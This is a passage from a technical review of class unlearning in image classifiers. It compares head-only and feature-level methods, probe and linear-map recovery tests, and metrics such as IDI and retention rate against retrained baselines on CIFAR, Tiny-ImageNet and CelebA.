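On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, TS-BGM and TS-BGRM have the same accuracies to two decimals in all four settings. Separately trained models would rarely match this closely, so some of these figures may be copying errors.

The results for TS-BGRM are more convincing than the argument that its first stage disrupts the model's predictions for the forgotten class. By the equations that Zheng and colleagues give, the weights move towards the forgotten images in that stage. One step changes the class's logit on the training image by

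$$\Delta z_y(x) = \eta\,(1 - p_y)\left(\|\phi(x)\|^2 - 1\right)$$

where the 1 comes from the reversed bias. For the toy network's cat photo, with features (3, 1, 0), the squared length is 10. At a learning rate of 0.1, the bias lowers the "cat" logit by 0.012 and the weights raise it by 0.12. The first stage would strengthen the class unless the features were very small.

The ablation is also puzzling because, without the reversal, the first stage should raise the forgotten classes' biases, yet TS-BGM ended with much lower biases than TS-BGRM. Either the second stage more than undoes the first, or the code doesn't match the equations. Zheng and colleagues have released the code, so others can check.

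Lower-Bound Hinge Regularization (LB-HR) is simpler. It trains the head on retained images and adds a penalty to the loss when a forgotten class's bias falls below a chosen limit $b_{min}$:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{c} \max(0,\; b_{min} - b_c)^2$$

The sum runs over the forgotten classes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Above the limit, the bias falls by $\eta p_c$ per step as usual. Below it, the penalty pushes the bias up by $2\eta\lambda(b_{min} - b_c)$. The two forces balance at

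$$b_c = b_{min} - \frac{p_c}{2\lambda}$$

so the limit is slightly soft. With $b_{min} = -0.05$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $p_c = 0.1\%$, for instance, the bias settles at −0.055. From then on, only the weights can lower the class's score further.

LB-HR does not completely hide the forgotten class. In the one-class setting on CIFAR-10, its Median Bias Gap is 49.68%, just below the 50% threshold, so the forgotten class still has the lowest bias in the head. TS-BGRM passes with 51.05%.

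Head-only fine-tuning left larger gaps than fine-tuning the whole network in all six settings, such as 0.125 compared with 0.072 for one class of CIFAR-10. This is plausible because the bias has to account for more of the forgetting when the shared layers cannot change. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the weight vectors reveal the forgotten class instead. Someone who has images of every class could check this using NC3, since a weight vector that points away from its class mean would stand out.

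### Which classes receive the forgotten images

"Redistribution" can also refer to predictions. Once a model stops labelling cars as cars, it must give them other labels. A model retrained without the class usually picks the labels of similar classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without the automobile class labelled most automobile images as trucks. If an unlearned model labels them differently, an observer can tell that it was not retrained.

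They built a test on this observation, which they call MIA-NN in one part of the paper and Class Membership Inference Attack (CMIA) in another. It has four steps:

1. Take a retrained model and a retained class, such as "truck". Train a simple classifier to tell truck images from images of other retained classes, using only the model's "truck" logit.
2. Apply this classifier to images of the forgotten class and record how many it accepts as trucks.
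3. Repeat this for every retained class. The class that accepts the most forgotten images is the nearest neighbour.
4. Fit a new classifier for that class to the unlearned model's logits, and compare its acceptance rate with the retrained model's.

These are the acceptance rates in percent:

| Model | Automobiles accepted as trucks (CIFAR-10) | 8s accepted as 3s (MNIST) | Beavers accepted as shrews (CIFAR-100) |
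|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 90.10 | 74.61 | 74.87 |
| Tilted reweighting | 83.63 | 71.25 | 71.42 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 76.65 | 58.67 | 56.76 |
| Random labelling | 35.18 | 46.11 | 11.08 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.14 | 19.28 | 14.42 |
| SCRUB | 9.74 | 8.05 | 7.54 |
| SalUn | 6.51 | 7.39 | 6.53 |

The paper contradicts itself about which result is good. It says in one passage that forgotten automobiles should be indistinguishable from trucks, but in the next it treats acceptance as a sign of insufficient unlearning. The scores make sense only when compared with the retrained model's, so the best result is the one closest to the retrained model's, whether that is high or low.

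Random labelling and SalUn do not favour the nearest class because they train on labels picked at random. The low score for gradient ascent is more surprising, because a step on the head alone should favour whichever other class already has the highest predicted probability. These runs also trained the shared layers, which may have outweighed that effect.

The remedy that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose is output reweighting. It sets the forgotten class's probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion:

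$$t_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_f} \quad \text{for } j \neq f$$

Here $f$ is the forgotten class, $p_j$ is the original model's probability for class $j$, and $t_j$ is the new target. Fine-tuning trains the model to output these targets on forgotten images. If the original model assigns a photo 90% automobile, 6% truck, 3% ship and 1% cat, the targets are 60% truck, 30% ship and 10% cat.

Retrained models assign even more probability than this to classes similar to the forgotten one. The tilted version therefore multiplies each target by $e^{\beta s_j}$, where $s_j$ is the similarity of class $j$ to the forgotten class and $\beta$ sets the strength, then rescales the results to sum to one. With similarities of 0.9 for truck, 0.5 for ship and 0.1 for cat, and $\beta = 2$, the targets become 79%, 18% and 3%.

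The untilted targets are exactly what the original model outputs under logit masking, so a model can match them perfectly without any change to its parameters. The nearest-neighbour test has the same limitation because it uses only logits. It can show that an unlearned model behaves differently from a retrained one, but passing it does not show whether information has left the network or moved within it.

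A second measure from the same paper, the average total variation distance, compares all the output probabilities on forgotten images with those of a retrained model. SalUn did far worse than retain-only fine-tuning on the nearest-neighbour test, but it does better on this measure, scoring 0.049 against 0.062 (lower is better). How close a method looks to retraining therefore depends on which outputs one compares.

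Predictions can still offer a clue about changes in parameters. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used their method to unlearn the willow tree class of CIFAR-100, the model classified 25% of willow images as palm trees, 17% as forests and 14% as oaks. Accuracy on maple trees fell from 73% to 47%. Lowering the willow bias alone could not have caused this drop, because it never changes the label of an image already classified as maple. Other parameters must have changed, but the drop does not identify which.

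### A redistribution score for groups of people

Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, asked whether forgetting one group of people affects others. The "bias" in the title means unfairness between groups, not bias terms. They used CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in the same space. CLIP classifies a photo by comparing the photo's vector with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a young woman", so the description vectors serve as the head's weights.

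The test images were 19,962 photos from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled as young or old and male or female. Haruna and colleagues tried three ways of making CLIP forget young women:

- Prompt Erasure replaces the description vector for young women with zeros.
- Prompt Reweighting also adds that vector to the three remaining ones, with more going to the most similar. This resembles the component along $\mu_k$ in Proposition 1, except that the classes receive unequal amounts.
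- Refusal Vector finds the direction from the average image of the other groups to the average image of young women, and removes it from all image and description vectors.

The first two leave the image vectors exactly as they were, so all information about young women stays in place.

The redistribution score is the average absolute change in accuracy over the retained groups:

$$RS = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq t} |\Delta Acc_k|$$

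where $t$ is the forgotten group. The absolute value hides whether a group gained or lost. The published changes for the smallest CLIP model, in percentage points, make it possible to separate the two:

| Method | Accuracy on young women after | Young men | Old women | Old men | RS | Part from gains | Part from losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Erasure | 0.00% | +0.88 | +71.19 | +0.03 | 24.03 | 24.03 | 0.00 |
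| Prompt Reweighting | 0.00% | −14.11 | +69.99 | +28.75 | 37.62 | 32.91 | 4.70 |
| Refusal Vector | 64.30% | −29.86 | +0.10 | −34.45 | 21.47 | 0.03 | 21.44 |

Haruna and colleagues treat a higher score as worse, so Refusal Vector ranks best here, although nearly all of its score comes from lost accuracy on young and old men. Prompt Erasure ranks worse, although no retained group lost accuracy. The original CLIP had evidently labelled many old women as young, and removing the option "young woman" corrected those errors, just as BiasShift corrects the labels of dogs that a model had mistaken for cats.

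Accuracy on old women rose by 71 points, which Haruna and colleagues describe as accuracy passing from young women to old women. This accuracy is calculated only from photos of old women, so it doesn't measure which label the photos of young women received. Their separate analysis of the image vectors gives better grounds for expecting that label to be "old woman", because the average vector for young women has a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the average for old women and only 0.885 with the average for young men. A direct measure would be the share of young women's photos that receive each remaining label.

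## Whether the forgotten class can still be read from the shared layers

Training only the head can bring forget accuracy to zero while leaving the shared layers unchanged. Most unlearning methods train the shared layers too, so it takes a separate test to find out whether their features still distinguish the forgotten class. They usually do, but so do the features of models retrained without the class, which makes a high score on this test weaker evidence of leftover information than it appears.

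### How the two tests work

Experimenters fit a linear probe to the frozen features of labelled training images from every class, including the forgotten one, and report its accuracy on test images of the forgotten class. The nearest-class-centre test involves no further training. It averages the feature vectors of each class's training images to get a centre $\mu_k$, and gives a test image the label of the closest centre:

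$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_k \|\phi(x) - \mu_k\|$$

Suppose the toy network's cat and dog centres are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), and a new cat photo has the features (2.5, 1.5, 0). The photo is 0.71 from the cat centre and 2.12 from the dog centre, so the test labels it a cat. Lowering the cat bias by 10 changes neither distance.

The probe can recognise a class whose images are widely scattered, because it can put large weights on a few useful features and ignore the rest. The nearest-centre test works only if the images gather around their average. In both tests the experimenter supplies labelled images of the forgotten class. A high score therefore means someone with cat photos could build a cat recogniser from the network's features, but not that the network still stores anything about the particular photos it trained on.

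Gao and colleagues ran both tests on the last shared layer. These are accuracies on the forgotten class for ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, in percent, averaged over all ten choices of class:

| Model | Output | Linear probe | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 77.35 | 47.06 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 47.67 | 89.71 | 89.63 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 |
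| SVD | 0.00 | 61.80 | 34.54 |
| Random labelling | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 62.72 |

After random labelling, the model never labels the forgotten class correctly, yet a probe still recognises 92.49% of that class's images, almost as many as in the original model. When Gao and colleagues tracked one such run, in which the model was forgetting airplanes, output accuracy fell to zero within the first few iterations, while both feature tests stayed high to the end.

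*FG-OrIU* (2026) reports a similar pattern in incremental unlearning, where deletion requests arrive one after another. New heads trained on the frozen features restored performance on the forgotten classes to between 15% and 70% of its original level.

### Retrained models recognise the class too

The second row of the table gives the main reason to doubt that these scores measure leftover information. Retraining excluded the forgotten class, but a probe on the retrained model's features recognises 77.35% of that class's images. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model's figure for a single class is 85.20%, higher than the original model's 75.00%.

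This happens because features learned for some classes also help identify others. A network that has learned to tell trucks from ships and horses responds to wheels, windows and fur. An automobile has wheels and windows but not a truck's shape, so its images produce a combination of features that few other images share. A probe trained on labelled automobile images can learn this combination.

Cai and colleagues checked that the information comes from training and not simply from the pixels. On CIFAR-100, their probe recognised 75.50% of forgotten-class images using features from a retrained ResNet-18, but only 4.61% using features from a network with random weights.

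The results also depend on whether related classes remain. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five, such as large carnivores. When Gao and colleagues removed one class, the other four in its group stayed in the training data. When they removed two whole groups (ten classes), the probe's accuracy on the retrained model dropped to 60.94%. The original model's score was nearly the same in both settings (75.00% and 75.90%), so the ten classes were not harder to recognise in general.

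General features explain why the retrained model scores well, but not why it beats the original on CIFAR-100. One possible reason, which Gao and colleagues do not test, is that a network packs the training images of familiar classes into tight clusters, while images of an unfamiliar class stay scattered. The probe would then assign a wide region to the unfamiliar class and correctly classify most of its test images, but also mistake images of other classes for it. In the retrained model, accuracy on the retained classes is 76.01% with the original head and 74.09% with the probe. The difference is about 190 test images, while the forgotten class has only 100. Probe accuracy on the forgotten class should therefore always be reported with the probe's accuracy on the other classes.

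Cai and colleagues measured recovery from retrained models in 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes. Recovery was higher where the original model was more accurate. Differences between datasets may explain part of this, since classes that are easy to tell apart raise both recovery and accuracy. But differences between datasets cannot explain why recovery also rose during retraining as the model became more accurate.

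Across Cai and colleagues' 21 main classification settings, the probe recognised 80.11% of forgotten-class images from the original models and 78.44% from the retrained ones. These averages understate the effect of retraining because 12 settings used a frozen pretrained network, so retraining changed only the head. In the other nine, the average difference works out at about 3.9 points. Retraining made more difference in other tasks. When they removed five classes from an image segmentation model, the probe's score on those classes (the overlap between predicted and true regions) was 67.56% for the original model and 42.26% for the retrained one.

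Pretraining further shrinks the difference between the retrained and original models. Gao and colleagues also tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, whose "retrained" version left out the forgotten class only during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The probe recognised 97.71% of forgotten-class images with the retrained model, against 98.17% with the original.

### The excess over retraining

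If a probe scores 77% on a model retrained without the class, only a score above 77% on the unlearned model is evidence that unlearning left information behind. The next table gives the excess over the retrained model in percentage points, calculated from the probe scores of Gao and colleagues, who used ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
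|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (accuracy, %) | 77.35 | 67.33 | 85.20 | 60.94 | 46.40 | 30.36 |
| Original | +16.7 | +26.7 | −10.2 | +15.0 | +14.4 | +35.7 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | +12.4 | +23.1 | −11.4 | +13.6 | +9.6 | +33.5 |
| NegGrad+ | −10.3 | +6.6 | −18.0 | +1.4 | +11.6 | +24.3 |
| SVD | −15.6 | +16.3 | −18.2 | +13.1 | +14.0 | +33.3 |
| Random labelling | +15.1 | +22.9 | −6.2 | +11.1 | +11.6 | +27.5 |
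| SalUn | +15.2 | +22.3 | −7.4 | +11.7 | +9.2 | +26.2 |
| SCRUB | −2.6 | +10.9 | −12.8 | +6.0 | +9.6 | +26.5 |
| UNSIR | +7.9 | +3.3 | −11.6 | +6.7 | +14.8 | +30.7 |

The original model's row is a check on the test, because that model has forgotten nothing. For one class of CIFAR-100, it scores 10 points below the retrained model, so the negative numbers in that column cannot count as removal. For one class of Tiny-ImageNet, the retrained model's score has a standard deviation of 17 points across the five classes tested, so the excesses over it are unreliable too.

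The last column gives the best evidence of leftover information. Retraining without 20 classes halves the probe's accuracy on them, while every unlearning method leaves it at least 24 points higher than in the retrained model. The standard deviations are between 2 and 5 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. After retain-only fine-tuning or SVD, the model's output is still correct for more than half of these images, but the other five methods bring output accuracy below 10%.

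For a single forgotten class of CIFAR-10, random labelling and SalUn leave almost all of the excess over the retrained model in place. SCRUB ends up near the retrained model, and NegGrad+ and SVD fall clearly below it, so these three methods must have changed the features substantially.

### Why two papers disagree about the retrained model

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran the same kind of probe with the same architecture and dataset and got a much lower figure for the retrained model:

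| Model | Probe, forgotten class (%) | Probe, retained classes (%) | Output, forgotten class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20 | 98.11 | 98.65 |
| Retrained | 45.14 | 98.26 | 0.00 |
| SCRUB | 46.02 | 98.08 | 0.00 |
| SSD | 70.24 | 97.37 | 0.00 |
| Amnesiac | 74.68 | 97.45 | 0.00 |
| POUR-D | 70.24 | 96.50 | 0.02 |
| POUR-P | 83.38 | 98.10 | 0.00 |

(Amnesiac is a form of random labelling. POUR-P is the projection from *POUR*, and POUR-D is a version that trains the network. Yong and colleagues also tested UNSIR and another method, Boundary Shrink, but both damaged the retained classes.)

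The choice of class cannot explain the gap between 45.14% and 77.35%, because Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes and found a standard deviation of only 4.6 points. Two other differences should have raised the lower figure, which comes from Yong and colleagues. Their forgotten set consists of training data, and a probe usually does better on images it was trained on. Their networks also started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which should make the features more general.

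The most likely cause is how the probe was trained. Yong and colleagues trained theirs for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, while Gao and colleagues do not state their settings. A short run is enough for classes that already form tight clusters, which would explain why the original model still scores 98.20%. In a retrained model, the unfamiliar class overlaps with other classes and differs from them in weaker features, so the probe needs more steps to find it. Shorter retraining may also contribute, since Yong and colleagues retrained for 50 epochs and Gao and colleagues for 200. Nobody has tested either explanation. Training the same type of probe on both kinds of model and recording its accuracy after 1, 10 and 100 epochs would be enough.

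An earlier experiment also suggests that the amount of data used to train the probe matters. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, trained new heads on only 2% of CIFAR-10, about 100 images per class. Heads trained on the retrained model's features reached at most 41% accuracy on the forgotten class, while those trained on features from models unlearned with random labelling and SalUn exceeded 82%. This gap of over 40 points is much wider than the 15 points Gao and colleagues found with the full training set. A probe trained on little data can recognise a class only if the features already separate it well. Limiting the probe's data may therefore distinguish leftover information from general features better than training the probe as well as possible.

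Probe scores from different papers are not comparable, but the differences between methods within each paper are fairly consistent across papers. Gao and colleagues and Yong and colleagues both find that, on one class of CIFAR-10, SCRUB scores close to the retrained model and random labelling scores far above it.

A probe can still identify a class after a method has projected that class's direction out of the features, as the 83.38% result for POUR-P shows.

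### Undoing unlearning with a linear map

A probe learns the forgotten class from new labelled images. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *One-Point Contraction*, avoided this by trying to reconstruct the original features. Their test, feature mapping recovery, fits a matrix $A$ that turns the unlearned model's features $\phi_u$ into the original model's features $\phi_o$:

$$A = \arg\min_A \sum_x \|A\,\phi_u(x) - \phi_o(x)\|^2$$

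The sum is over a small calibration set that excludes the data to forget. The original head can then classify the reconstructed features. Jung and colleagues applied this to 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Accuracy on the forgotten data returned to within 5–15% of the original model's. Jung and colleagues call this pattern shallow forgetting and conclude that current methods only distort the features in a way that a linear map can reverse.

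The test gives better evidence than a probe of where the information is, provided the calibration set contains no images of the forgotten class. The map can then learn only from the directions in which retained images vary. In the toy network with relocation, the cat photo has the features (1, 3, 2) and differs from the dog photo only in the third. That feature is zero for every retained image, so the map would learn nothing about it and would not recover the cat. Successful recovery therefore suggests that the information did not move to features used only by the forgotten class.

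This test needs the retrained model as a control, just as probes do. If two networks have both learned general features, an approximately linear map may relate those features. The original head would then classify cats correctly using features from a network trained without cat images. The test also requires the original model, whose head already contains information about the forgotten class.

### Metrics that build in a standard

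The Information Difference Index (IDI), from Jeon and colleagues, includes the comparison with retraining in its formula and covers several layers. Let $Y$ be 1 for images of the forgotten class and 0 for all others, and let $Z_\ell$ be the features at layer $\ell$. The mutual information $I(Z_\ell; Y)$ measures how much the features reduce the uncertainty about $Y$. With $u$, $r$ and $o$ for the unlearned, retrained and original models, the index is

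$$\text{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left( I(Z_\ell^{u}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r}; Y) \right)}{\sum_\ell \left( I(Z_\ell^{o}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r}; Y) \right)}$$

An IDI of 0 matches retraining, and an IDI of 1 matches the original model. A negative value means the method removed more information than retraining would. Any edit confined to the head, such as BiasShift, scores exactly 1.

Nobody can compute the mutual information of a deep network's features exactly, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it by training a second network. For a batch of $B$ images with features $z_i$ and labels $y_i$, they maximise

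$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{f(z_i) \cdot g(y_i)}}{\frac{1}{B} \sum_{j} e^{f(z_i) \cdot g(y_j)}}$$

Here $g$ holds one vector for each of the two labels, and $f$ turns features into a vector of the same length. The value rises as $f(z_i)$ matches its own label's vector better than it matches the label vectors of other images in the batch. $f$ consists of the network's own later layers, reset to random weights, so the estimate is also a probe, but a non-linear one.

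Suppose one image in ten belongs to the forgotten class, so that the mutual information is at most 0.325 (in natural units). These are invented values for a network with three layers:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum of differences from retrained | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlearned, A | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
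| Unlearned, B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Model B has a perfect score even though its second layer holds as much information as the original's, because the excess there cancels a deficit in the third layer. Reporting each layer separately avoids this. The index also becomes unstable when the original and retrained models hold nearly the same information, as happens with pretrained networks, because the denominator is then close to zero.

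The same kind of ratio can be calculated from the probe results of Gao and colleagues, by dividing each method's excess by the original model's. For one class of CIFAR-10, the two measures agree well:

| Method | IDI, CIFAR-10, 1 class | Share of the probe excess, CIFAR-10, 1 class | IDI, ImageNet, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.74 | 0.102 |
| Random labelling | 0.830 | 0.91 | 1.002 |
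| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.91 | 0.343 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | −0.15 | 0.517 |
| COLA | 0.010 | not tested | 0.040 |

COLA, Jeon and colleagues' own method, pulls the images of each retained class closer together, so that forgotten images collapse into those clusters, and then fine-tunes the whole network. The last column shows that how deeply a method forgets can differ between datasets. On ImageNet, SCRUB left half of the excess information and fine-tuning left only a tenth, but on CIFAR-10 SCRUB left less than fine-tuning did.

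The Knowledge Retention score (KR), which Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ESC*, introduced, uses a different standard. It is the accuracy of a linear probe on the forgotten and the retained classes, and the target for the forgotten classes is zero, whatever a retrained model would score. Lee and colleagues also divide the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class by the original model's accuracy to get a retention rate:

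$$\text{retention rate} = \frac{\text{probe accuracy on the forgotten class}}{\text{original model's accuracy on it}}$$

They calculate this on training images. Applied to the test accuracies of Gao and colleagues, the formula gives 98% after random labelling on CIFAR-10 and 82% for the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, the model retrained without one class has a retention rate of 115%. Retained knowledge cannot exceed 100%, and this model never saw the class, so "retention" is a misleading name for the score.

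To combine the two accuracies, Cai and colleagues take a harmonic mean, where $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the probe's accuracies on forgotten and retained classes in percent:

$$HM = \frac{2\,(100 - D_f)\,D_r}{(100 - D_f) + D_r}$$

On one class of CIFAR-10, the scores calculated from Gao and colleagues' accuracies are 11 for the original model, 14 for random labelling, 36 for retraining and 54 for SVD. A method therefore has to do better than retraining to get a high score.

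### Methods that aim below the retrained level

Gao and colleagues propose a head whose weight vectors cannot turn away from the class means. In this class-mean-feature (CMF) classifier, the weight vector of each class always points at that class's current mean, measured from the average of all the means:

$$w_k = \frac{\mu_k - \mu_G}{\|\mu_k - \mu_G\|}$$

At the start of every epoch, the method recomputes these vectors and freezes them. It then trains only the shared layers on the usual unlearning loss, so the features have to change. The extra computation is about one pass over the data per epoch, without any gradients. These are the results for one class of CIFAR-10, in percent:

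| Method | Probe, forgotten class, standard head | Probe, forgotten class, CMF head | Output, forgotten class, CMF head | Output, retained classes, CMF head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 92.49 | 85.71 | 80.70 | 94.27 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 84.68 | 78.07 | 94.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 68.02 | 54.50 | 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 60.68 | 33.78 | 92.51 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 31.16 | 12.91 | 91.79 |

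The CMF versions score below the retrained model on the probe in only 19 of 30 results across five methods and six settings, although Gao and colleagues write that they consistently score lower. UNSIR is the only method that scores lower in all six settings. Random labelling and SalUn with CMF stay above the retrained model's 77.35%.

The comparison with the standard head is also uneven, because Gao and colleagues raised the learning rate 20-fold for random labelling and SalUn and 50-fold for SCRUB when they added CMF. On CIFAR-10, they kept the same rate only for NegGrad+ and UNSIR. The new head made no real difference to NegGrad+, but it cut the probe's accuracy after UNSIR by 54 points. The head can therefore change the features, though not with every method.

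The main drawback is that the models no longer forget at the output. With random labelling and CMF, the network still labels 80.70% of the forgotten class correctly. Blocking the class afterwards by lowering its score would fix this without undoing the changes to the features. Accuracy on the retained classes fell by at most about two points on CIFAR-10 but by more elsewhere. In the pretrained vision transformer, random labelling with CMF cut the probe's accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-100 class to 24.60%, but also lowered its accuracy on the retained classes from 89.93% to 84.79%.

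ESC, which Lee and colleagues propose alongside KR, involves no training. It finds the main directions in the forgotten class's features and removes the first few percent of them from every image's features. Removing the cat photo's direction in the toy network changes the cat's features to (0, 0, 0) and the dog's to (−0.8, 2.4, 0), so the two photos are still easy to tell apart. One-Point Contraction, which trains the network to shrink all forgotten features towards zero, has the same problem when only one class is forgotten. ResNet-18's features are never negative, so their sum is close to zero for forgotten images and larger for the rest, and a linear probe could use that sum to identify the forgotten images. If several classes shrink to the same point, however, a probe cannot tell those classes apart.

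The method of Cai and colleagues, ERASE, avoids this by making forgotten images look like retained ones. They designed it for services that keep their network private and release only its features. The network stays as it is, and ERASE edits the features in four steps:

1. It discards the part of every feature vector that the head ignores, since a probe could find the class there.
2. If the model assigns an image to the forgotten class $c$, ERASE picks a retained class $k$ at random as the image's target.
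3. It moves the image's features from the distribution of class $c$ to that of class $k$.
4. It moves the features slightly further, if necessary, until the head confidently predicts $k$.

With a single feature, the third step would be

$$u = \theta_k + \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_c}(z - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the forgotten class's mean and standard deviation, and $\theta_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the target's. Suppose cats have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and dogs have 1 and 1. A cat photo with the value 3.5, one standard deviation above the cat mean, moves to 2, one standard deviation above the dog mean. The full method does this for all features together, using covariance matrices. ERASE predicts the target's mean and spread from the network and the forgotten images, while a second version, ERASE-M, uses statistics that the service stored for every class before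 the deletion request.

Cai and colleagues prove a limit on what any classifier can recover when all classes are equally common. If $Q$ is the distribution of forgotten images that ERASE moved to class $k$, $P$ is the distribution of real images of $k$, and $\pi$ is the share of the forgotten class that went to $k$, then the best possible classifier recognises at most this fraction of the moved images:

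$$\frac{KL(Q \,\|\, P)}{\pi - 1 - \ln \pi}$$

$KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If a forgotten class spreads evenly over nine retained ones, the denominator is 1.31, so a divergence of 0.13 limits recovery to 10%. Spreading makes recovery harder. If the forgotten class is cats, for example, real dogs outnumber the cats mixed in with them by nine to one, so a classifier is most accurate when it labels them all dogs.

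For the same reason, a class may still be detectable even when accuracy on it is zero. Cai and colleagues so also trained detectors to tell forgotten images from retained ones, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random forgotten image above a random retained one. Guessing gives 50%. With 20 forgotten classes of CIFAR-100, the detector reached 90.4% on the features from ERASE and 50.4% on those from ERASE-M. Averaged over the 21 settings, a linear probe recognised 0.04% of forgotten-class images after ERASE-M. *R-ESC*, a successor to ESC, moves only the mean of the forgotten class onto that of a retained one, and detectors with two hidden layers still averaged an AUC of 89.1% against it.

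The edited features remain mostly useful for new tasks, such as recognising people who were not in the training data, and each edit takes milliseconds. But ERASE removes nothing from the parameters, so anyone who obtains the network can skip the edit and read the forgotten class from the original features. ERASE suppresses the class one step before the head, and this protects it only while the service controls access to the network.

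### Whether retraining is the right goal

Lee and colleagues argue for a stricter goal than matching a retrained model. They reason that a person who asks for deletion can't trust the removal if the model can still use the forgotten knowledge, even if only because it can rebuild that knowledge from the remaining data. Cai and colleagues give the example of a service that deletes someone's face on request but continues to release face features. A customer with photos of that person can still train a classifier to recognise them, and retraining the network would not prevent this. Jung and colleagues also prioritise strong erasure over similarity to a retrained model.

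Yong and colleagues keep retraining as the reference because, they argue, it shows what a model looks like without the influence of the forgotten data. They retrained ten models to allow for random variation, and present the comparison as a diagnostic, not as a rule for every use of unlearning. Results on language models suggest a further difficulty with any single reference. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) applied one unlearning procedure to six models that had received the same kind of training in different orders. The procedure suppressed only the exact phrasing it targeted in four of the models, but also suppressed a paraphrase in the other two.

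The two sides mostly address different questions. Retraining removes the influence of the data, and Cai and colleagues accept that it meets this goal. KR and ERASE concern a capability, which a model can acquire from other data. The capability matters for the face service, so a probe score of 78% is a failure even if retraining gives the same score. But retraining is the better reference for testing whether unlearning removed what the network had learned from the forgotten images. Features that arise from dogs and horses alone are not information about the deleted cats, and a method that destroys them to reach zero also harms the classes it should keep.

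### Presence and movement

Even if a probe detects the forgotten class clearly better in the unlearned model than in a retrained one, this shows only that the information is present, not whether it has moved. Gao and colleagues, Yong and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues all train a new probe for each model, which adapts to whichever features carry the class. Applying a probe trained on the original model to the unlearned one would be more informative, much like putting the original head back, but this probe could also fail because all the features had shifted.

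A low linear-probe score can also be misleading. Cai and colleagues tested LEACE, an edit that makes the average features of all classes equal. Over their 21 settings, a linear probe then recognised 22.83% of the forgotten images, but a small neural network trained on the same features recognised 71.01%. Most of the information was still there in a form the linear probe could not read.

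## Which layers unlearning changes, and what restoring them shows

Most of the probes described so far read only the last shared layer, so they can show whether the class is still readable there, but not which layers unlearning changed or which change stops the model from predicting the class. Researchers have investigated this by measuring where the updates go and comparing the features of different models. They have also intervened by freezing layers or restoring the original features.

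### Where the updates land

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, studied SalUn, which updates only the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the forgotten class. They used ResNet-18, whose eight residual blocks form four groups of two. For each part of the network they computed its share of the gradient's energy:

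$$\text{share of a part} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{part}} g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the forgotten class's loss with respect to weight $i$. If a network had only two weights, with gradients of 3 and 1, the first would have 90% of the energy. Before unlearning began, groups 3 and 4 and the head together had about 92% of the energy on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100.

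Habbati and colleagues conclude that updates concentrate in the late layers whichever weights a method selects. But most of the weights are there too. The sizes in this table follow from their figures on SalUn's selection for CIFAR-10:

| Part of the network | Share of all weights | Share of gradient energy | Share of the part's weights that SalUn selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution, groups 1 and 2 | 6% | 8% | 65% |
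| Group 3 | 19% | 9% | 55% |
| Group 4 and head | 75% | 83% | 48% |

The late parts with 92% of the energy hold 94% of the weights, so an average weight there gets less energy than one in the early layers. The gradient on retained images also had about 95% of its energy in these parts, so the pattern isn't specific to forgetting. The 92% describes where most of the updating happens, but it isn't evidence that those layers store the information about the class.

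### Whether SalUn finds a class's own weights

If SalUn found the weights that belong to a class, its selections for cats and for trucks should differ. Habbati and colleagues compared selections with the Jaccard index $J$, the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of all weights and together cover three quarters, so chance gives $J = 1/3$. Their specificity index rescales the overlap between different classes:

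$$\text{specificity index} = \frac{J_{\text{other}} - 1/3}{1 - 1/3}$$

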